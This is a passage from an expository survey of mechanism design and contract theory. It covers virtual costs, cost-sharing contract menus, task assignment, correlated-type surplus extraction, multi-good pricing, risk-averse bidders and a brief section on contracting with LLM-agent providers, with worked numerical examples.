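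A strict budget is harder to handle, because too many suppliers may accept. Eden and colleagues propose making the offers one at a time until the money runs out. The buyer deals only with the more expensive suppliers or only with the cheaper ones, depending on how much each group is expected to contribute. This secures at least a fifth of the highest possible expected gain. When virtual costs do not always rise with costs, the buyer may need to choose at random between two prices for the same supplier, as in Myerson's ironing.

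### Types that change over time

Agents often learn more after they sign a contract. A customer's needs change, or a supplier finds that a job is easier than expected. Pavan and colleagues extend virtual surplus to such cases, building on a two-period model of regulation that Baron and Besanko published in 1984. The agent earns a rent only on what it knows at signing, because the principal can charge in advance for the expected benefit of anything the agent learns later. In each period, the deduction from the surplus is

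(1 − F(θ₀))/f(θ₀) · Iₜ · ∂u/∂θₜ,

where θ₀ is the type at signing, θₜ is the type in period t, and F and f describe the principal's beliefs at signing. The impulse response Iₜ measures how much a small change in θ₀ would change θₜ.

Suppose buyers' tastes at signing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one buyer's taste is 0.8, and half of any difference in taste carries over to the next period. If quality q costs q²/2, the seller supplies this buyer with 0.2 less than the efficient quality in the first period, 0.1 less in the second and 0.05 less in the third. The shortfall would stay at 0.2 if tastes never changed, and would disappear after the first period if each period's taste were independent of the last.

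Pavan and colleagues also apply the formula to a series of auctions in which bidders learn what an object is worth to them by winning and using it, as advertisers do when they buy clicks. The seller sets each bidder's handicap, (1 − F)/f, from the bidder's first report and keeps that handicap in all later rounds. Two bidders who looked identical to the seller at the start may therefore face different handicaps.

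## Private cost combined with hidden effort

So far, a supplier's cost has been a fixed number. But most suppliers can lower their costs through effort, for example by bargaining harder with subcontractors or supervising a site more closely. The buyer usually sees the final bill but not the effort, so it can't tell whether a low bill means the supplier's costs were low to begin with or that the supplier worked to reduce them.

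Suppose a job would cost between 40 and 60 without special effort, and a supplier who works hard can cut that by 20. A bill of 40 may come from a supplier whose cost was already 40, or from one who started at 60 and worked hard. The buyer would like to reward only the second supplier, but any reward for a bill of 40 goes to the first one too.

### Seeing the bill but not the effort

The standard model of this problem comes from Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) called their work an important contribution to the theory of regulation when it awarded Tirole the economics prize.

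Chu and Sappington's *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* models a buyer who needs one unit of a good. The supplier knows its innate cost x, which has distribution F and density f. It can lower this cost by y through effort, which has a disutility of y²/(4k). The buyer sees only the realised cost, x − y. The efficient reduction is y = 2k, where the marginal disutility of effort, y/(2k), equals the marginal saving of 1. The net saving is then 2k − k = k.

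In the example, k is 10 and x is spread evenly from 40 to 60. A buyer who could see x would ask for a reduction of 20 and pay x − 10, or 40 on average. The two most familiar contracts both cost the buyer 50:

- Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps everything it saves, so it makes the efficient effort. But the price has to be 50 to attract a supplier with an innate cost of 60, and the average supplier earns a rent of 10.
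- Under cost reimbursement, the buyer pays exactly the realised cost. The supplier earns no rent but has no reason to make any effort, so the average bill is 50.

Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, point out that without hidden effort, a regulator who observes a firm's cost for free can simply reimburse it. The firm then makes no profit whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. Random errors in the observed cost do no harm if the firm cares only about its average profit. But when the firm also chooses how much hidden effort to make, it can take part of its rent as slack, by working less, instead of in money.

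### The optimal cost reduction

A supplier with an innate cost of 50 can pass for one with an innate cost of 51 by producing the same bill with one unit less of cost reduction. It collects the same payment and saves the effort. The supplier's rent U must therefore fall, as x rises, at the rate at which effort becomes costlier:

U(x) = U(b) + ∫ₓᵇ y(s)/2k ds,

where b is the highest innate cost. This is the envelope formula again, with y/2k in place of the chance of being hired. The buyer sets U(b) to zero and averages the rents as before. Adding the realised cost and the compensation for effort gives the buyer's expected payment:

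E[ x − y + y²/4k + (F(x)/f(x))·y/2k ].

The expression in brackets is the virtual cost when the supplier can also choose its effort. With no cost reduction, it equals x, because the buyer reimburses the cost and leaves the supplier no rent. With the full reduction of 2k, it equals the ordinary virtual cost, x + F/f, minus the net saving from effort, k. Between these extremes, the supplier bears a share y/2k of its own cost, and the buyer pays the same share of the deduction F/f.

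Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

y = 2k − F(x)/f(x),

or no reduction at all where F/f is above 2k. In the example, F/f is x − 40, so y is 60 − x. At an innate cost of 50, the supplier cuts 10. One more unit would save 1 and take effort worth 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. But it would also raise the rent of every cheaper supplier by 0.05, and with ten times as much probability below 50 as in a unit interval at 50, that costs another 0.5.

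The cheapest supplier makes the efficient effort, because there is no cheaper supplier whose rent this would raise, and all others make less than the efficient effort. The buyer pays 46.67 on average, compared with 50 under either of the simple contracts.

Incentives weaken more slowly as innate cost rises if low-cost suppliers are rare. Chu and Sappington let F be ((x − a)/(b − a)) raised to the power δ, where a and b are the lowest and highest innate costs. A higher δ makes high costs more likely. The optimal reduction is 2k − (x − a)/δ. With δ = 4 in the example, a supplier with an innate cost of 60 cuts its cost by 15 instead of 0. This larger reduction raises the rents of lower-cost suppliers, but the buyer seldom meets them.

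The supplier's effort is hidden, but the problem is still one of screening. Choosing an effort amounts to choosing a bill, which the buyer sees, and anyone who knew the innate cost x could work out the effort from the bill. For this reason, Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) note in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, economists often call such problems "false moral hazard". Honest reporting requires that the bill never fall as x rises. Where the supplier makes some effort, the optimal bill is x + F/f − 2k, so the virtual cost x + F/f must not fall as x rises, which is the same condition as in ordinary procurement.

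Laffont and Tirole's regulator differs from a buyer who only wants to pay less. As Armstrong and Sappington explain, it values the firm's profit as highly as the consumers' gain, but each dollar raised in taxes costs society 1 + Λ dollars. A dollar of rent therefore costs society only Λ, and the optimal reduction becomes

y = 2k − (Λ/(1 + Λ))·F(x)/f(x).

If Λ is 0.3, a supplier with an innate cost of 50 cuts its cost by 17.7 instead of 10. A regulator who does not mind leaving money with the firm can offer much stronger incentives.

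### A menu of cost-sharing contracts

The buyer can get these efforts without asking for the innate cost by offering a menu of contracts. Each contract pays a fixed fee and reimburses a share of the realised cost. A supplier who bears half of its cost keeps half of whatever it saves, so it reduces its cost by half the efficient amount. To get a reduction of y, the buyer must reimburse a share 1 − y/2k.

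| Innate cost | Fixed fee | Share reimbursed | Cost reduction | Bill | Total payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 45 | 33.75 | 25% | 15 | 30 | 41.25 | 5.63 |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 | 40 | 45 | 2.50 |
| 55 | 13.75 | 75% | 5 | 50 | 51.25 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The supplier with the lowest innate cost chooses a fixed price, and the one with the highest chooses full reimbursement. A supplier with an innate cost of 50 gains a net 2.50 from its own contract. If it took the fixed price of 40 instead, it would cut its cost from 50 to 30 and make 10 in money, but the effort would be as bad for it as losing 10, so its net gain would be zero. Its net gain would also be zero under full reimbursement.

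Since each bill in the table identifies one supplier, the buyer could replace the whole menu with a single schedule that states the total payment for each bill c:

payment = c + (60 − c)²/80.

The linear contracts have an advantage if luck also affects the bill. Suppose a supplier aims for a bill of 40, and the bill turns out to be 30 or 50 with equal odds. The average payment is still 45 under the linear contract, but it is 46.25 under the schedule because the schedule is curved. Gottlieb and Moreira cite several papers showing that, under certain conditions, random costs do not make the buyer worse off.

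The menu works only if the reimbursed share rises with the innate cost, which requires F/f to rise. This condition is stronger than regularity, but many common distributions meet it. A full menu is complicated, and a later section compares it with menus of two contracts.

### Auctioning the contract

When several suppliers can do the job, the buyer must choose one and motivate it. Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, showed that the buyer can handle these decisions separately, using an auction to select the supplier and then a linear incentive contract to motivate the winner.

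The effort formula does not depend on the number of bidders, for the same reason that the reserve price does not. Asking a given type for more effort brings savings and raises rents only when that supplier wins the job. With identical distributions, the chance of winning multiplies both effects equally, so the optimal reduction is still 2k − F/f. Competition increases effort only because the winner tends to have a lower innate cost.

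In the example, the buyer can run a second-price auction for the right to choose from the menu in the table. A supplier with an innate cost of 50 would gain 2.50 from the menu, and one with an innate cost of 55 would gain 0.63. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, as in any second-price auction, so the first supplier wins and pays 0.63. It chooses the same contract and makes the same effort as it would without a rival, and keeps 1.88.

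This matches Laffont and Tirole's results. The winner's fixed transfer decreases with its own announced cost and increases with the second-lowest announced cost. A winner that announces a lower cost also bears a larger share of cost overruns.

| Bidders | Winner's average cost reduction | Average payment, optimal auction | Average payment, fixed-price auction | Average payment if the buyer saw innate costs |
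|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 46.67 | 50.00 | 40.00 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 41.67 | 43.33 | 36.67 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 36.19 | 36.67 | 33.33 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 33.48 | 33.64 | 31.82 |

With five bidders, the best auction saves the buyer only 1.3% compared with a plain fixed-price auction. Competition already keeps the winner's rent low, so the buyer gains little by using weaker incentives to reduce it further.

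McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, reached a similar conclusion for agents who produce output instead of saving costs. They found that the optimal contract is linear in output in a broad range of circumstances. An abler agent keeps a larger share of what it adds to output, so its effort is closer to the first best.

A simpler approach is to announce one cost-sharing rule for all suppliers and let them bid for the fixed fee. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, studied this arrangement with bidders who may be risk averse. Reimbursing part of the cost shares the risk. It also shrinks the differences between the bidders' expected costs, which makes them bid more aggressively. But it weakens the supplier's incentive to keep costs down. The best such contract never reimburses the whole cost, though it may be a fixed-price contract.

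With two risk-neutral bidders in the example, the best common rule reimburses a third of the cost, and the buyer pays 42.22 on average. With five bidders, the best rule reimburses a sixth. Unlike the menu, this rule depends on the number of bidders, because a single reimbursement rate has to control both effort and competition.

### When success is uncertain

In Laffont and Tirole's model, anyone who knows the agent's innate cost can work out its effort from the bill. In many jobs, though, even a hard-working agent may fail. *Matching Tasks to Agents* studies a principal who assigns one task to one of several agents. Each agent privately knows its cost of effort and its chance of success if it makes that effort. An agent who makes no effort always fails. The principal sees only whether the task succeeds, and pays only for success.

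The agent's incentives depend only on the ratio of its cost to its chance of success, so Myerson's method applies even though it normally can't handle two unknowns per agent. An agent with a cost of 10 and a 50% chance of success needs a payment of at least 20 for success, and so does one with a cost of 18 and a 90% chance. For any offer that makes effort worthwhile, the second agent's expected gain is 1.8 times the first's, so both rank such offers the same way, and no mechanism can give either a strict reason to choose differently from the other.

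An agent's chance of getting the task must therefore not rise with this ratio. The principal still cares about the success probability, which enters the agent's virtual utility, the counterpart of virtual surplus. If the task is worth 1 and an agent's types run from the lowest ratio to the highest, the virtual utility of a type with success probability p, ratio r and prior probability μ is

p(1 − r) − (r − r′)·P/μ.

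Here r′ is the next lower ratio, and P is the sum of prior probability times success probability over all types lower in the order. The deduction is the rent that the principal must leave to those types, and the principal pays this rent only when they succeed.

Virtual utilities often need ironing in this setting, because a type with a low ratio may be of little use. Suppose the task is worth 100 and an agent is equally likely to be one of two types:

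| Cost | Chance of success | Payment needed for success | Virtual utility | Ironed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| 36 | 90% | 40 | 52 | 30 |

The principal would much rather hire the second type, but any payment that attracts the second type leaves the first even better off relative to what it needs, so the principal has to treat the two alike. With one such agent, the principal offers 40 for success and earns 30 on average.

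With several agents, the principal gives the task to the agent with the highest ironed virtual utility, if that utility is positive, as in Myerson's auction. The principal can also pay the winner, if it succeeds, the highest ratio it could have reported and still won. This makes honesty a dominant strategy without reducing the principal's profit.

The same paper compares this optimum with the profit of a principal who sees every agent's type but still has to pay agents enough to get them to work. With N agents and K types each, the optimal mechanism earns at least 1/(NK) of that profit. The proof uses a simple mechanism that picks one agent and one success payment in advance. The better-informed principal's profit is at most the sum of NK terms, one for each type of each agent, and the simple mechanism earns at least the largest of them.

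No general guarantee can be better by more than a constant factor, since in some cases the optimum earns at most 8/(NK) of the benchmark. In these cases, each type after the second leaves the principal half the margin of the one before but is twice as common, so the principal earns the same from every success payment that attracts at least one type. With one agent and nine such types, seeing the type would multiply profit by five. These examples are deliberately extreme, and seeing the type only doubles the firm's gain when costs are spread evenly and effort is not an issue, as in the earlier one-supplier example.

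The structure fails when there are several different tasks, because an agent has a separate ratio for each task. One type may have a lower ratio than another for the first task but a higher ratio for the second, so there is no longer a single order of types along which the chance of being hired must fall.

A best mechanism may not exist. In one example with two tasks, nearly all agents are sure to complete task 1 if they try but cannot do task 2, and a few agents are poor at both. To stop the poor agents from claiming task 1, the principal offers them a tiny chance of being assigned task 2, with an enormous payment for success. Halving the chance and roughly doubling the payment still deters them and costs the principal slightly less, so every such scheme can be improved. Caillaud and colleagues describe a similar effect in auditing, where very rare audits with very large fines come close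 to the full-information outcome. A limit on payments or fines rules out these schemes.

### When one contract is best for everyone

Laffont and Tirole's buyer gains by offering a different contract to each type. Gottlieb and Moreira find no such gain in a model where the agent may have any kind of private information about its costs and its chances of success. They assume that both sides are risk neutral and that the agent has limited liability, so the principal can never demand money from it. They also assume that all types rank contracts in the same order by how strongly they encourage effort, which is always true when the only outcomes are success and failure.

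Suppose success is worth 100 to a principal, who offers two contracts. The first pays a bonus of 50 for success, and the second pays a fixed 10 plus a bonus of 30 for success. An agent with a 40% chance of success chooses the second, which pays 22 on average. If the principal withdraws it, the agent has to take the first, which pays 20 on average for the same effort, so the principal saves 2. The larger bonus may also lead the agent to work harder, which benefits the principal further because each additional success brings in 100 and costs 50 in bonus.

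The argument works only if no agent leaves when its preferred contract is removed. Limited liability ensures this, because an agent can always accept the remaining contract, make no effort and lose nothing. By contrast, in the earlier procurement example, a buyer who kept only the fixed price of 40 would lose every supplier with an innate cost above 50. Limited liability would also rule out that contract, because a supplier would lose money if its bill unexpectedly came to 45.

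Gottlieb and Moreira's result agrees with the ironed rule for a single task. Under that rule, a buyer facing only one agent hires every type up to some cutoff ratio and offers them all the same payment for success. Offering different types different payments becomes useful only when several agents compete.

A menu of contracts can be optimal when more than two outcomes are possible. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, effort costs the agent 1/2. Without effort, a poor result occurs half the time and two better results, A and B, occur a quarter of the time each. With effort, one type of agent gets result A half the time, and the other type gets result B half the time. The principal can pay the first type 2 for result A and the second type 2 for result B, which costs 1 on average. A single contract that motivates both types has to pay 2 for either result, which costs 1.5 on average.

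A menu can also be better than a single contract when the principal can see effort, or when agents are risk averse and value the insurance of a low-powered contract. But Gottlieb and Moreira prove that, with finitely many types and effort levels, a single contract is usually still optimal if their ranking condition fails only slightly.

They apply the model to a regulated firm whose effort affects its cost only on average. Under their conditions, the regulator should offer every firm the same contract, which in some cases is a price cap. They offer this as an explanation for why menus of contracts are rare, citing Bajari and Tadelis's observation that most construction contracts are variants of fixed-price and cost-plus. Menus may also be rare because they improve too little on simple contracts to be worth using.

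### Delegating work to language-model agents

Contract theorists have begun to study customers who delegate tasks to providers of AI agents. A provider may secretly use a cheaper model than the customer expects, or use too little computation. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) assume that the provider chooses a model and how many tokens (units of text) the model will generate. The customer sees only the quality of the result and pays the provider a share of the result's value.

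Quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a ceiling. Each model has a minimum share of the value, τ, below which the provider would generate nothing. If only one model is available, the customer does best to pay a share of √τ. When τ is 0.04, for example, the customer pays a fifth of the value, the provider reaches 80% of the model's ceiling, and the customer keeps 77% of the first-best surplus. If a more capable and more expensive model is also available, the provider may switch to it once the provider's share passes a threshold. The customer may then do best to pay exactly that threshold share.

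Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to pairs of open-weight language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. When both sides chose their strategies with simple learning algorithms, they settled close to the predicted contract and response.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of checking the work. The customer gets a cheap, rough evaluation first and can then pay for a better one. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces a result worth 2 to the customer. The rough evaluation gives no information, and the better one costs 1. The first-best surplus is 1, but the customer gains nothing because it must spend 1 on checking and pay the provider 1.

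Saig and colleagues give efficient methods for finding the best contract when there are few models to choose from. In general, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is computationally intractable. If the customer can check at random, there may again be no best contract, because the customer can keep making checks rarer and the payments that depend on them larger.

Both papers assume that the customer knows what each model costs to run, so neither has a distribution of types, a virtual cost or an information rent. The provider in Sreenivas and Larson's setup still makes a profit, but only because the customer cannot charge it a fee in advance. If the customer could, it would let the provider keep the whole value of its work and collect the first-best surplus as the fee.

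The relevant benchmarks are the surplus when the customer can see which model the provider uses, and the best contract given limited liability and the cost of checking. The Bayesian optimum becomes relevant if providers also have private costs and the customer knows their distribution. Sreenivas and Larson mention earlier work on providers with unknown costs, in which Saig and others instead look for contracts that are robust to those costs.

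## What the result assumes, and what changes without each assumption

Myerson assumes that the seller knows the distribution of each bidder's value, an assumption the next section drops. His proof also uses six other assumptions, each needed for a particular step.

| Premise | Step that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Types are independent | A liar expects to pay what an honest agent of the pretended type expects to pay |
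| Each type is one number | Types have a single order, so rents add up along a line |
| Agents are risk neutral | Agents care only about average payments |
| The principal keeps to the rules | Agents can safely report their types |
| The work or object is worth the same to the principal whatever the agent's type | In regular cases, the best agent to choose is also one that honest reporting allows |
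| Staying out is worth the same to every type | If the type with the lowest value or highest cost takes part, so does every other type |

### Correlated types and side bets

When values are correlated, bidders with different values have different beliefs about their rivals. The seller can then design payments that cost a liar more than an honest bidder who makes the same report.

Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value the object at either 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. Each bidder therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value. The higher of the two values averages 70, so this is the most any seller could earn on average.

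Suppose the seller gives the object to the bidder who reports the higher value, charges that value, and breaks ties with a coin toss. A bidder with a value of 100 would be tempted to claim 10. The rival's value is 10 a third of the time, and the lying bidder then has a one-half chance of buying for 10 and gaining 90, so lying is worth 15 on average.

To prevent this, the seller attaches a side bet to every report of 10. The bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet, since 2/3 × 15 equals 1/3 × 30. A bidder with a value of 100 who reports 10 expects to lose 2/3 × 30 − 1/3 × 15, or 15, which cancels the gain from lying. The seller collects the full 70 and the bidders earn no rent.

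If the seller can never pay the bidders, the maximum falls to 66⅔. The seller achieves it by refusing to sell to anyone with a value of 10 and charging everyone else 100.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can extract the full surplus. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, state that the condition for a finite number of types is that no type's beliefs about the other agents are a mixture of the beliefs of that agent's other types. Suppose a middle type's beliefs were halfway between those of a low type and a high type. Any bet that cost the low and high types 10 on average would also cost the middle type 10, so the seller could not use it to punish them for claiming to be the middle type without also punishing an honest middle type.

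When the number of types is fixed and finite, almost all correlated distributions meet this condition. The seller can run an ordinary second-price auction and charge each bidder an entry fee that depends on the other bidders' reports. In 1992, McAfee and Reny extended the result to continuous types, where the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full surplus. They wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". If bidders earn no rent from private information once types are even slightly correlated, virtual valuations matter only when types are exactly independent.

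A buyer of work can use the same method with a single supplier. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, credit Riordan and Sappington (1988) with showing that a principal may reach the first best if a public signal correlated with the agent's type arrives later. Suppose a job costs a supplier either 20 or 60, and an industry cost index will later match the supplier's cost level three times out of four. The buyer pays 20 to a supplier that reports 20. A supplier that reports 60 gets 80 if the index is high and nothing if it is low. Reporting 60 therefore brings an average payment of 60 to a supplier whose cost is 60 and 20 to one whose cost is 20, so neither gains by lying.

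### Why sellers do not extract everything

The side bets become enormous as the correlation weakens. The table shows the bet that Myerson's seller would need at different levels of correlation, if each bidder's value is still equally likely to be 10 or 100.

| Chance that the rival has the same value | Bidder pays if the rival reports 100 | Bidder receives if the rival reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 30 | 15 |
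| 60% | 54 | 36 |
| 51% | 562 | 540 |
| 50.1% | 5,625 | 5,603 |

A bidder who values the object at 10 is unlikely to risk 5,625 for it, and may not have the money. In *Continuity in auction design*, Robert (1991) studied bidders who are risk averse or have limited liability. According to *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004), Robert found that with such bidders, the seller's profit changes smoothly as the correlation between their values disappears. These bidders earn rents when their values are independent, so they must also earn them when their values are nearly independent. Laffont and Martimort later found the same for bidders who can collude.

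Collusion would be easy in Myerson's example. If both bidders always claim to value the object at 10, the seller gives it away and pays out 20. Neither bidder can gain by deviating, so this is a second equilibrium. Myerson also gives a version of the payments that makes honesty the only equilibrium.

The seller must also know the bidders' beliefs precisely. If a bidder with a value of 10 thinks there is a 60% chance, instead of 66.7%, that the rival also has a value of 10, the bet with stakes of 30 and 15 has an expected loss of 3, and the bidder does not take part. The payment rule for independent values does not have this weakness. Brooks and Du (2021) add that bidders may find the extraction mechanisms too complicated to use.

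The seller also cannot let bidders learn about each other, a condition that Laohakunakorn examines in a thesis on auctions. In Myerson's example, a bidder with a value of 100 who discovered that the rival's value was 10 would also claim 10. The bidder would then collect 15 from the bet and have a 50% chance of gaining another 90, so the expected gain would be 60.

Neeman's objection applies even if bidders are risk neutral, have unlimited money and never collude. Extracting the full surplus requires that an agent's beliefs reveal the agent's preferences. Suppose two types of the same bidder have identical beliefs about the rivals but value the object at 10 and 100. Any side bet costs both types the same on average. To extract the full surplus, the seller must sometimes sell to the lower type, and the higher type can then imitate the lower type and gain 90 each time it wins.

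In an example from Neeman, two people decide whether to pay for a shared good that each values at 0 or 1. The good costs between 2/3 and 1, so it is worth buying if either of them wants it. If their values are independent, no voluntary scheme can ensure that they buy the good whenever it is worth buying, because each is tempted to let the other pay. If each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value, side bets solve this problem. But the problem returns if some people who don't want the good have the same beliefs as people who do. As a group that includes such people grows, the chance that it buys the good falls towards zero.

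Theorists disagree about whether such types are exceptional. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, consider a seller who is unsure which of two models describes the bidders, so the seller's beliefs are a mixture of both. If either model contains types with the same beliefs but different values, so does the mixture, and full extraction fails. They conclude that full extraction is possible only in exceptional cases. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "exceptional", and Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with them.

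The disagreement matters little in practice, because Gizatulina and Hellwig also consider full extraction unlikely. Sellers do not know enough about how bidders' beliefs depend on their types. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) models this ignorance by requiring that agents be honest and willing to take part under every belief they might hold. Whether the seller can still extract the full surplus then depends partly on how uncertain the seller is about those beliefs. Zhou (2025) considers a principal who knows the distribution of only some of the agents' private information and judges each mechanism by its worst case over the rest.

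A seller can still make some use of correlation without side bets, by letting one bidder's price depend on the others' bids but never charging anyone more than the object is worth to them. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2022), in *Rigidity in Mechanism Design and its Applications*, note that finding the best auction of this kind is computationally intractable in general. But an auction that Ronen proposed in 2001 always earns at least half as much as the best one. It offers the object only to the highest bidder, at the price that maximizes expected revenue given the other bids. In Myerson's example, that price is always 100 and the auction earns the full 66⅔.

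Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that if bidders only have to break even on average, then for some distributions that fail Cremer and McLean's condition, any rule that earns a fixed share of the maximum revenue must be extremely complicated. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, avoid the problem by studying a seller who controls what bidders learn and commits to giving them independent signals.

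### More than one good

If a seller has two goods, one buyer may value good A more than another buyer does but value good B less, so neither is the higher type. The lies that tempt a buyer then depend on what the seller offers. In the earlier task-assignment problem, each agent also had two private numbers, a cost and a success probability, but this difficulty did not arise because only their ratio affected the agent's choices.

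A seller of two goods can earn more by pricing them jointly, even when a buyer's values for them are independent. Suppose one buyer's values for A and B are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100. Selling each good separately at its best price of 50 earns a total of 50 on average. Selling only the pair, for 81.65, earns 54.43, because a high value for one good often offsets a low value for the other, so buyers differ less in what they would pay for the pair. Manelli and Vincent showed in 2006 that the best mechanism offers either good for 66.67 and both for 86.19, which earns 54.92.

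Lotteries can also help, although they never do with one good and one buyer. Suppose three kinds of customer are equally common, and each customer may accept only one offer:

- X values A at 20 and B at nothing.
- Y values B at 50 and A at nothing.
- Z values A at 60 and B at 70.

If the seller offers B for 50, Z could gain 20 by buying it, so the seller can charge at most 110 for both goods. Also offering A for 20 would bring in 20 from X, but Z could then gain 40 by buying A alone, so the price of the pair would have to fall by 20, to 90. The seller can instead charge 10 for a 50% chance of getting A. X is willing to buy this, and Z would gain 20 from it, the same as from the pair at 110. The seller therefore collects 10 from X without lowering the price of the pair, and average revenue rises from 53.33 to 56.67.

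Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny showed in *Maximal Revenue with Multiple Goods* (2015) that the seller's maximum revenue can fall when buyers' values rise. This cannot happen with one good and one buyer, because the seller can keep the same price and sell at least as often. With two goods, a buyer whose values rise may switch to a cheaper one, so keeping the same prices can reduce revenue.

For example, suppose 60% of customers value A at 10 and B at nothing, 20% value A at 10 and B at 60, and 20% value A at 50 and B at 100. Each customer may again accept only one offer. The seller can charge 10 for A, 60 for B and 110 for both. The first group then buys A, the second buys B and the third buys both, so average revenue is 40 per customer.

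Now suppose the middle group's value for A rises from 10 to 20. These customers would rather buy A and gain 10 than pay their full value for B. To keep selling them B, the seller has to lower B's price to 50, and then lower the price of the pair to 100 so that the keenest customers do not switch to B. Average revenue falls to 36, and no other set of offers earns more.

Zuo (2017), in *Generalizing Virtual Values to Multidimensional Auctions*, shows how to define virtual values for several goods. Zuo writes the seller's problem as a linear program. Its solution assigns a weight ζ(w, v) to each constraint that stops type w from imitating type v, and the weight is the amount of revenue the seller would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. If type v has probability μ(v), its virtual value for good j is

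vⱼ − Σ ζ(w, v)·(wⱼ − vⱼ)/μ(v),

where the sum covers every type w that might imitate v. As in Myerson's formula, the deduction measures the rent that serving v leaves to other types. In the example, the middle group is tempted to imitate the first and the keenest group is tempted to imitate the middle one. The weights are 0.4 and 0.2, which gives these virtual values:

| Share of customers | Values for A and B | Virtual values for A and B | Buys |
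|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 and 0 | 3.33 and −40 | A |
| 20% | 20 and 60 | −10 and 20 | B |
| 20% | 50 and 100 | 50 and 100 | Both |

Each customer gets the goods for which their virtual value is positive. The virtual values of those goods total 36 per customer on average, which equals the average revenue per customer. When several buyers compete, each good goes to the buyer with the highest virtual value for it, if that value is positive.

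With several goods, a seller can't apply the formula directly because the weights come from solving the linear program, which may be extremely large and whose solution already specifies what to offer. With one good, the order of the types fixes the weights in advance, apart from ironing, so the seller needs to know only the distribution to use Myerson's formula.

Two other properties of the one-good auction no longer hold. With several goods and several buyers, requiring that honesty be a dominant strategy may reduce revenue. Zuo shows that if all values are independent draws from the same distribution, the requirement loses no revenue only when selling each good separately is optimal. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, found that when buyers have several pieces of private information that also affect what others would pay, no auction is efficient in general.

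### Risk-averse bidders

Revenue equivalence depends on bidders caring only about their average gain. A risk-averse bidder will give up some profit in a first-price auction to reduce the chance of losing, but will still bid their value in a second-price auction. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, proved that under fairly weak conditions, a first-price auction with risk-averse bidders earns more than an English or second-price auction with the same reserve price.

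When bidders are risk averse, the revenue from Myerson's optimal auction is no longer an upper limit. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each one's utility is the square root of their gain. In a first-price auction they bid two thirds of their value, instead of the half they would bid if they were risk neutral. Average revenue is then 4/9, compared with 1/3 in a second-price auction. The first-price auction earns more than the 5/12 from Myerson's optimal auction, even without a reserve price.

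Maskin and Riley show that neither of these standard auctions is optimal. The seller could charge bidders for insurance against losing, but the insurance would make low bids less risky and so more attractive. In an important class of cases, an auction that fully insures every bidder earns no more than a second-price auction. The seller does better by making low bids risky, because an eager buyer loses more than a reluctant one by not getting the object.

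Under Maskin and Riley's conditions, losing bidders must pay a penalty if they bid low and receive compensation if they bid high. The most eager type of bidder is fully insured, and every other active bidder is better off winning than losing.

In one of their examples, differences in risk attitude alone let the seller extract the full value from a single buyer. Suppose the buyer either values the object at 5 and is risk neutral, or values it at 9 and would refuse any gamble that might mean paying 10. The seller offers a choice between a fixed price of 9 and a coin toss that sets the price at either 10 or 0. The low-value type takes the coin toss and pays 5 on average, and the high-value type pays 9. Neither type earns a rent, even though there is no rival whose value the seller could use in a side bet.

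Risk neutrality is most plausible when the stakes are small compared with the bidder's wealth, as when a large firm bids for many small contracts. It is less plausible for a small supplier whose survival depends on one job.

### Principals who cannot commit

The revelation principle assumes that the principal will not use the agents' reports against them. Suppose the seller in the original one-buyer example cannot promise to stop after one offer, and both sides value second-round gains at 80% of first-round gains. The seller's best first offer is then 45 instead of 50, and the buyer accepts it only if their value is above 75. Otherwise, the buyer waits for the second offer, which is 37.5. The seller's expected revenue falls from 25 to 22.5.

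The seller may do much worse when there are many rounds in quick succession. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good under these conditions would have to charge close to the competitive price from the start, because buyers would otherwise wait for price cuts.

Asking for the buyer's value doesn't solve this problem, because a buyer who admitted to a value of 90 without getting the object at once would face a price of 90 in the next round. Vasiliki Skreta nevertheless showed in *Sequentially Optimal Mechanisms* (2006) that a seller facing one buyer over a fixed number of rounds can do no better than post a price in each round. In later work on several bidders, she found that the seller should still choose the bidder with the highest virtual valuation in each round, updated for what earlier rounds revealed. The reserve prices, however, should reflect the possibility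 of another auction.

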